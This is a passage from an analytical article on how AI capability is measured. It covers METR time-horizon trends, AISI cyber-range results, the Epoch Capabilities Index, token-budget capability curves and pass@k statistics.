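Comparisons between neighbouring releases changed even more than the trend did. On the first suite, the November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version's, but on the revised suite the two were almost equal. The gain from o3 to GPT-5 grew from 47% to 77%, while the gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 shrank from 109% to 50%. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was therefore a bigger step than OpenAI's GPT-5 on the first suite but a smaller one on the revised suite.

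METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, as naturally happens when tasks are added without a strict rule for choosing them. It still considers the revised suite better, and the drop in the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times supports this view.

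Errors in the human timings, by contrast, had little effect on the trend in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, although a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks is therefore a bigger concern than timing errors when measuring the speed of progress.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. Some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. METR ran two models, o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, on the new tasks with its old software before their developer withdrew them.

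For the trend since 2019, METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days. Reusing those estimates makes this agreement weaker evidence, because the earliest points strongly influence the slope of the line. Nobody can now run the full history of frontier models on one set of tasks. Evaluators can at best test each new model alongside a few old ones while those are still available, and keep a core of unchanged tasks from one suite to the next.

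### Few models and a choice of starting date

Only 11 models on the revised suite set a new record when they came out, so a single unusual release can affect the trend. METR sometimes measures a release late, or skips it for lack of capacity, which leaves gaps in the data. To test whether one model drives a trend, evaluators can refit the line with each model removed in turn. When AISI did this with its cyber data from before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model produced that trend. The test can't reveal an error that affects all the models.

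The starting date has a larger effect. On METR's first suite, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 165 since 2023 and 109 since 2024. On the revised suite, it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 since 2024. A writer could make progress look steady by citing the 196-day figure or explosive by citing the 89-day figure, and both would be arithmetically correct.

Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time is used. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025 to the end of 2026 gives about 22 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 45 hours with 131 days, and 122 hours with 89 days. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Her forecast allowed for some acceleration, but the two faster trends would both exceed 40 hours.

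Recent periods are the most relevant to what comes next, but they contain the fewest models. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, with no very large jumps. Three months later, Opus 4.5 came out with a horizon more than twice GPT-5's on the same suite. By January, METR's estimate for the period since 2024 was 109 days, shorter than his figures for both 2024 and 2025.

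The 89-day figure has another weakness. GPT-4o, one of the leading models of 2024, had a horizon of only 5 or 6 minutes, within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with human time. A trend that starts with models of that generation therefore includes a stretch where a small improvement in ability greatly lengthened the horizon. This probably explains part of the apparent speed since 2024, but it can't explain fast growth among models that were already past 30 minutes.

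Some evidence from outside METR's data also supports an acceleration. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found one on three metrics but not on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. It had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change there. The three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. Companies have aimed their training at these skills, and Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

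### Cyber ranges

AISI also compares models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to complete a long series of connected steps. AISI records whether the agent finishes the whole range and how many steps it completes. Ranges test whether an agent can sustain a plan better than a collection of separate tasks does.

The earliest two ranges are "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, and "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a version saved at a different point in the model's development), which did better. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports how many attempts the earlier version completed.

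By December, AISI had built a harder range, "Zero Energy". According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and no planted route to success.

| Range | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| "The Last Ones" | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
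| "The Last Ones" | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower" | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| "Zero Energy" | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| "Zero Energy" | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| "Zero Energy" | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains.

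Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had the same name, but the newer one completed "The Last Ones" twice as often. With ten runs each, that result alone is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap of three or more successes would occur about a quarter of the time if both had the same chance of success. The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, so the improvement was probably real. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability can occur without a new release. Published scores should therefore include the model's version and the test date as well as its name.

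The "Zero Energy" results are much less likely to be due to luck. AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same range as a control, and it failed every time, while its two successors succeeded in every run that finished. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in 12 runs in a row only one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range is probably higher than that. The results can't show whether OpenAI is ahead of its competitors, because AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on this range. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users would not get the same performance.

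An agent's success rate can jump from 0% to 100% without a similar rise in ability. Suppose a range has 32 steps and an agent has the same chance of completing each one, with no retries. At 90% per step, it finishes the whole range 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 52% of the time, and at 99.5%, 85% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden breakthrough when evaluators count only complete successes.

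Completion counts also stop being informative once two models succeed every time. "Zero Energy" took five months to build, and both Astra models saturated it the first time AISI tested them, but they still differed in time and cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for a successful run by GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model was 2.8 times as fast and 61% cheaper. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration in the test, so the exact figures need some caution.

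### Joining many tests on one scale

Instead of maintaining one suite forever, an evaluator can connect many tests through the models that took more than one of them. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI. Indices of this kind generally assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its ability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

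The slope *s* measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose an old model scores 40% on an easy test and a middle model scores 90%. On a hard test, the middle model scores 20% and a new one scores 50%. If both slopes are 1, the middle model is 2.6 units above the old one, and the new model is 1.4 units above the middle one. The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one, although they have no test in common. An index can use this method to cover models that companies have withdrawn and tests that newer models have saturated.

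OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially led the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within a week. Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

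*The Epoch Brief* listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points higher than Lee did. Epoch AI probably refitted the index with new results, which can shift the score of a model that hasn't changed. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate, so small gaps between models don't mean much. Faults in the underlying tests also affect the index. If developers and outside evaluators used different scaffolds or budgets, the resulting differences in scores appear in the index as differences in ability.

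A single overall score can also hide which skills improved. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. A company using the overall ranking to choose a model for writing code would have picked GPT-6 Astra, despite its lower software engineering score.

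In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. Lewis's reason is that each one measures something related to capability rather than capability itself. Without such units, we can't say that one release was a big leap and another a small step, or that progress is exponential, because the shape of the trend may come from the scale.

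The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra support him. On Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher on the index, which is about three and a half months of ordinary progress. On "Zero Energy", GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra completed the task in every run that finished. Neither result is wrong, but they suggest very different sizes of improvement. The objection matters less for claims about which model is better, because GPT-6 Astra did better on both measures and a change of units can't reverse that order.

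A high position on the index also does not mean that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

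## Capability as a curve over test-time compute

A capability curve shows a model's score at every budget, whereas most of the comparisons so far gave each model one budget per test. Evaluators can read the whole curve from a single set of long runs, without repeating the test for each budget.

### From single runs to a curve

For each run *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the final score and *κ*ᵢ the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. McFadyen and colleagues define the curve for that run as

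*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *t* ≥ *κ*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise

With binary scoring, *s*ᵢ is 1 if any of the agent's submissions was correct, so the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment of success. A failed run stays at 0 throughout. The capability curve is the mean over all *N* runs:

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ(*t*)

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times with a budget of 10 million tokens. It succeeds after 400,000 tokens in the first run, 1.5 million in the second and 6 million in the third. It gives up after 3 million tokens in the fourth run and reaches the limit without succeeding in the fifth. The curve then shows a success rate of 20% at a budget of one million tokens, 40% at two million and 60% at ten million. An evaluator who allowed only one million tokens would have reported a third of the score at ten million.

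Even the 60% is a lower bound, because the fifth run might have succeeded at 12 million tokens and a curve defined this way can never fall. The fourth run would still have failed, because the agent had already stopped. If the evaluator extended these same runs, the score would be between 60% and 80%. Under the same rules, a larger budget could add at most the share of runs that reached the limit. If the curve is still rising at the limit, agents were still succeeding there, so some of the unfinished runs would probably have succeeded too.

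The definition is generous in that a run keeps its credit even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most tests, with the largest drop on HealthBench and no drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

Estimating low-budget performance from long runs also assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under a tighter limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, favours this method because it compares a model with itself on the same run, which removes differences between unrelated runs. But an agent that knows its limit may plan around it. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested a machine-learning agent under several time budgets, with prompts that differed only in the stated limit and the reminders of time left. The agent's performance after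 the same elapsed time varied significantly with the stated limit. A curve taken from long runs is therefore most reliable when the agent doesn't know its budget.

### Long tasks run out of tokens first

A fixed token budget is more limiting on tasks that take humans longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 AISI cyber tasks with the time a human expert needs. This minimum rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the human time raised it by about 62% to 100%, with a lot of variation between tasks.

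"The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, takes a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures, even for models that could finish the attack with more. The best models differ mostly on long tasks, so an evaluator who sets a small budget will miss most of the difference between them.

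AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. This is a steeper increase than AISI's own measurements show. With an exponent of at most 1, a task that takes a 40-hour week would need at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, which would be tens or hundreds of millions. The rule is useful as a warning about week-long tasks, but not for setting a token budget.

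### Seven tests with large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, who mostly work at AISI, drew capability curves for twelve models on seven tests. Budgets covered tokens of every kind.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Complete technical jobs on a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repair and extend real software | 100 | 30 million |
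| FrontierMath | Solve very hard mathematics problems by writing code | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (hard subset) | Give medical advice | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions | 100 | 5 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text | 71 | 50 million |
| "The Last Ones" | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

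Six models took the first five tests: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same ReAct scaffold, which compacted the conversation whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. Each model made five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one, the scaffold reported to the agent whether each submission was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The results for the two cyber tests came from earlier AISI work with very similar rules, which covered ten models on the CTFs and five on "The Last Ones".

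Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. To avoid paying for repetition, the researchers ended a run when a separate language model judged three or more submissions to be the same answer. They deliberately kept the rest of the scaffold simple, so their curves show what an ordinary scaffold can achieve with more tokens. A scaffold built for a particular test might do better.

### What the usual budgets miss

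The researchers then compared each model's score at the budget that evaluators normally use with its score at the full budget. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budgets are time and turn limits converted to tokens. In the table, ± shows the spread, apparently between models. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the tests easier to compare.

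| Test | Usual budget | Full budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

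On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread in gains across models is nearly as large as the average gain. Some models must have gained very little from the extra tokens while others gained 20 points or more. Correcting every model's score by the same amount for "low budget" would therefore be wrong for most of them.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on software tests would rise little with budgets above the usual ones. That is fair for SWE-Bench Pro but doubtful for TerminalBench, where the full budget was only 1.4 times the usual one. TerminalBench scores rose almost as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath scores, although this estimate is rough because the range was so narrow. The figure used for TerminalBench's usual budget, 7.3 million tokens, also corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, the longest on the test. The median limit is 15 minutes, and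 the shortest corresponds to about 932,000 tokens, so the usual evaluation allows far fewer than 7.3 million tokens on most tasks.

In its own summary, AISI reports that raising budgets from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. This is much larger than the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points because it is measured from one million tokens, near the bottom of the usual range for both tests, while the smaller gains are measured from the top. Most of the improvement happens between those two starting points.

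AISI doesn't specify whether it means 25 percentage points or a relative increase of 25%. The FrontierMath results suggest a relative increase. An 11.7-point gain to an average of 62.5% is a relative gain of 23%, close to the 22% AISI gives for mathematics and academic questions. The two software tests ended at around 66%, so a relative gain of 25% would be about 13 points.

HealthBench is the clearest case of a larger budget making little difference. Scores rose by a third of a point at the full budget, which was 625 times the usual one. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. The HealthBench agents had no tools for checking their advice. However, in half of the runs the scaffold gave them the score of each answer, and the larger budget still added only about half a point, so a lack of feedback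 probably isn't the whole explanation.

### When a curve goes flat

To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply it rose over the last doubling of the budget:

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here *y* is the score in per cent and "cap" is the full budget. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.301, so dividing by it converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. If a score rises from 50% at 5 million tokens to 52% at 10 million, *g* is 2/0.301, or 6.6 points per tenfold increase. The researchers counted a curve as flat if *g* was below 1, meaning the score rose by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

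By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the cyber CTFs at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, and only Opus 4.6 was still improving at the end. On FrontierMath, the older models levelled off first.

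Two of the five models levelled off on "The Last Ones". Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have been unable to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve can therefore come from a weak model or a very strong one, and *g* alone doesn't distinguish them.

The threshold is also very sensitive to chance. With 100 tasks and five runs each, two late successes out of 500 runs are enough to make a curve count as rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per model and condition, one late success raises *g* to 5.5. Such small numbers seem to explain the SWE-Bench Pro results, where Opus 4.5 was still improving only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it, for no obvious reason.

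A flat curve can also come from the rules of the test. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 68.7% of runs succeeded, the repetition guard ended 31.0%, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. Even with a billion tokens, those same runs could not have scored above 69.0%, because the guard had already stopped nearly all the failed runs. The curve therefore had to be flat at 30 million tokens, regardless of what the models could have done with the rest of the budget.

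Removing the guard might have made no difference, since an agent that submits the same answer three times may have no better idea. But a scaffold that pushed the agent towards a new approach might have produced successes later in the run. The same doubt applies to any test with a turn limit, a short timeout or poor handling of old messages. To find out whether a plateau is real, evaluators should first check how the failed runs ended. If most stopped early, the curve is weak evidence of how the model performs with a large budget.

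When a newer model keeps improving on tasks where an older one has levelled off under the same rules, the rules can't fully explain the older model's plateau. This happened on FrontierMath, so the older models' plateaus there probably reflect a real limit on what they could do, at least with that scaffold.

### Cyber tasks and the logarithm of the budget

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study that AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, had already found signs of this. Each organisation ran some of its private cyber tests on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They found that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

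Success rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the token count, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t*₀) + *m* log₂(*t*/*t*₀)

AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, so *m* is about 5.4 points. If the line continued, each further 5.4 points would require doubling the number of tokens, and the model would reach 50% at around 650 million.

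The straight line probably reflects the choice of tasks as well as the ability of the models. Longer tasks need more tokens, so each larger budget makes another group of tasks feasible. If a suite has about as many tasks that need 10 to 20 million tokens as tasks that need 20 to 40 million, the success rate rises by about the same amount at each doubling. A suite with many short tasks and few long ones would give a curve that flattens early, even for the same model. The slope therefore applies to a model on a particular suite and can't be assumed to hold on another.

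Individual runs were still fairly inexpensive. AISI's cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per run. The expense comes from repetition, since five $10 runs on each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model. AISI acknowledges that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

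The pattern doesn't extend to all security work. *Beyond Success Rate* applied lower money and token limits to completed runs and found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with both. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks as defenders, more spending brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some weaker performers. The difference could arise because a hacker knows at once whether an attack worked, while an investigator may not know whether a conclusion is right. This explanation fits AISI's account of HealthBench.

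### Tests that cost hundreds of dollars per run

Budgets of 50 million tokens are still small for work that takes a person weeks. Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode to test agents on such work and launched it in June 2026. An agent must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and try some of the tests, but about a third stay hidden until the end. The new program passes only if its output matches the original's exactly on every test. The 25 programs range from small utilities to tools for analysing genetic data.

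According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, other software tests often limit spending to $1 to $10 per task. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a genetics program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. If the agent spent at an even rate, a $10 limit would have stopped it after 33 minutes, 4% of the way through the run. The longest run Epoch AI describes lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

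The best versions from the gotree run passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing an unusual case in a rarely used command. Epoch AI treats the task as nearly solved, which seems reasonable, but under binary scoring the run is a failure. Binary scoring can therefore hide progress on long tasks even when the budget is large enough.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Some of the success may come from memory, because the programs are public and the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI argues that memory doesn't explain most of it. Models recreated several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed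 on some they had memorised.

Even on MirrorCode, scores depend on the rules. The original study allowed a billion tokens per attempt, and more on the largest programs, with no time limit. Epoch AI's public leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but stops every attempt after seven days, which would have ended the 19-day run before it was half done. The leaderboard also leaves out the smallest programs and uses fewer programming languages, so Epoch AI warns against comparing its scores with those in the study. Running the leaderboard's 30 tasks three times each would cost about $22,600 per model if every attempt cost as much as an attempt at gotree.

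FrontierML, a test that Induction Labs published in October 2026, varies money instead of tokens. Each agent has 12 hours and a budget of $10, $50 or $200 to build a machine-learning model for one of 21 tasks, and can spend the money on training, data and calls to other models. Money is a broader resource than test-time compute, but varying it produces a similar kind of curve. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, gives the results for the $10 and $200 budgets, and EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) adds the $50 result for Claude Opus 5.5.

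| | $10 | $50 | $200 | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | – | 66.1 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 10.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | – | 29.6 | 3.2 |

Opus 5.5 gained 7.0 points from the first step and 6.4 from the second. These gains equal 10.0 and 10.6 points per tenfold increase in budget, so its scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of the budget, much like AISI's cyber results. Three data points are too few to establish a general rule. The size of one model's lead over another also depends on the budget, as Opus 5.5 was 20 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at $10 and 29 points ahead at $200.

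The human researcher stayed ahead of Opus 5.5, but the gap narrowed from 10.6 to 7.3 points. Earlier agents lost ground to people as budgets grew. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2025) compared agents and people on machine-learning research problems. The best agents led when both sides had two hours, people were narrowly ahead with eight, and people scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts. The two tests use different tasks and resources, so they don't prove that agents have caught up in using extra resources. RE-Bench does show that two capability curves can cross, in which case no single budget gives the right ranking.

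### Choosing a budget

The right budget depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The high end of the curve shows what a well-funded attacker could do, and the low end shows what almost anyone could do for a few dollars. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting both.

For the high end, AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which are found by raising the budget until a model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve at all, stops growing. Suppose a model can solve 41 tasks with 5 million tokens, 50 with 10 million, 54 with 20 million and still 54 with 40 million. Then 20 million is enough to find out which tasks it can solve, but may be too few to measure how often it solves them, because some runs might need more tokens to succeed. The next model may need a larger budget, so evaluators have to repeat the check with each release and give every model in a comparison the largest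 budget that any of them needs.

Human task times can help set a first token budget. "The Last Ones" takes an expert about 20 hours and needed at least 30 million tokens. With AISI's exponents, a similar 40-hour task would need at least 49 to 60 million. These are the fewest tokens a success would take, so a sensible first budget would be several times larger. Irregular suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, which helps in judging whether an attack is affordable. But performance can keep rising well beyond that budget, so testing only there may understate what a model can do.

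When full runs are too expensive, evaluators want to forecast their results from shorter ones. They can't extend the straight line indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. *EdgeBench*, a set of 134 tasks on which agents work for 12 hours or more, found that average performance closely follows an S-shaped curve when time is on a logarithmic scale (*R*² = 0.998). The middle of an S-curve looks straight, so this finding is compatible with AISI's.

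The difference matters a lot for forecasts. Suppose a model's true score is 80/(1 + 10/*t*) per cent with a budget of *t* million tokens, so it can never exceed 80%. It scores 27% at 5 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 53% at 20 million, which is a straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Extending that line to 160 million gives 93%, while the true score is 75%. An evaluator with only the first three results cannot tell that the curve will flatten.

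A close fit to existing results doesn't show that a curve can predict new ones, and an average over 134 tasks would look smooth anyway. A better test would be to fit the curve to the first four hours and see how well it predicts the score at twelve hours. Agents in the short and long runs would also need the same information about their time limit, given how much that information affected the machine-learning agent. AISI is developing forecasting methods, but whether lower-budget runs can predict high-budget performance is still on its list of open questions. Until that question is answered, evaluators who want to know what a model can do with 100 million tokens need to let at least some runs use that many.

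## Long attempts, many attempts, resubmission and feedback

Evaluators can use the same token budget in different ways. With 100 million tokens, they can give an agent one long run or ten runs of 10 million each. They can allow one submission per run or hundreds, and they can have the model reason briefly or at length before each action. Researchers describe longer runs, more runs, more submissions and longer reasoning all as more test-time compute. But these help on different tasks, and some models benefit more than others, so two evaluators with the same budget can measure different gains between the same two releases.

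### The chance that at least one run succeeds

Giving a single run more compute is called serial scaling, and paying for more independent runs is called parallel scaling. The usual score for parallel runs is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* independent runs succeeds. If an agent has a chance *p* of solving a task in one run, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

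pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 20% chance per run, five runs give 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

In practice, nobody knows *p*. An evaluator who sees two successes in ten runs could put 0.2 into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that this method gives too low a result on average. If the true chance is 20% and many evaluators each make ten runs, their estimates of pass@5 average about 59% instead of 67%. The paper's own estimator removes this bias. For *n* runs with *c* successes, it is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success:

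pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With two successes in ten runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The estimator assumes that runs are independent and that *n* is reasonably large compared with *k*. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using it on the unit tests for a single submission, because those tests all check the same attempt.

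Evaluators also have to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its runs on a set of ten tasks. If its chance of success is 20% on every task, pass@5 is 67%. If it always solves two of the tasks and never solves the other eight, pass@k is 20% for any k.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In *TRACE* (2026), a study of agents that search for answers over many steps, single runs succeeded 59.7% of the time. Four runs raised the success rate to 80.1%, compared with the 97% expected if every question had been equally hard for the agent.

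### When someone has to pick the right run

pass@k counts a success even if nobody could have told it apart from the failures. That is fair when a reliable checker exists. A hacker knows which of ten attacks opened the system, and a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. For a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis, ten answers of which one is right may be worth little more than a single answer.

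*TRACE* compared pass@k with a majority vote among the answers and with a selector trained to recognise good runs, to measure how much of the gain from multiple attempts remains when a program has to choose the answer.

| Runs per question | pass@k | Trained selector | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| 4 | 80.1% | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| 16 | 90.9% | 78.6% | 75.5% |

With 16 runs, the selector captured 19 of the 31 points that pass@k added to the single-run score. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of having an agent choose among its own runs, and all three scored below pass@k. GPT-5 sometimes rejected a correct result even when it had only one to judge. Choosing also uses tokens, and *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) criticizes most comparisons for not counting them in the same budget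 as the runs.

If a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, extra attempts can raise accuracy only up to a limit. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of producing a correct program and a 5% chance of producing a faulty one that still passes the tests. If the agent keeps trying until a program passes, that program has an 80% chance of being correct, however many runs it took. More attempts therefore can't bring the agent level with a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt.

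Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models also produced more of these false successes on two programming benchmarks. When they penalized false successes, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Today's models are much stronger, but the limit still applies to any model with an imperfect checker because it follows from the arithmetic.

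### One long run or ten short ones

When the total token budget is fixed, each of ten runs gets a tenth of it. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of success in one run of 10 million tokens. If its chance with one million is 5%, the chance that at least one of ten short runs succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, the same as for the long run. With an 8% chance per short run, the total is 57%, and with 2% it is 18%. On a task like "The Last Ones", which no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens, ten runs of 10 million would all fail.

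McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison by reanalysing their existing runs. To simulate splitting the budget across ten runs, they counted only the successes that came within a tenth of the total budget. The table shows the average results for six models at each test's full budget, and the total budget at which ten runs began to beat one.

| Test | One run | Ten runs | Gain in points | Splitting starts to pay at |
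|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million tokens |

The two tests with large gains require only a written answer. An agent can write one in a few thousand tokens, so a tenth of the budget is plenty. On the other three, the agent has to explore files, run programs and build on the results, and every new run repeats that work. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget helped only once each of the ten runs had 2.3 to 3 million tokens.

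Users are least likely to get the biggest gains, because these depend on picking the right answer from several attempts. Software usually comes with tests that can identify a working version, but a patient with ten pieces of medical advice has no similar way to tell which is right.

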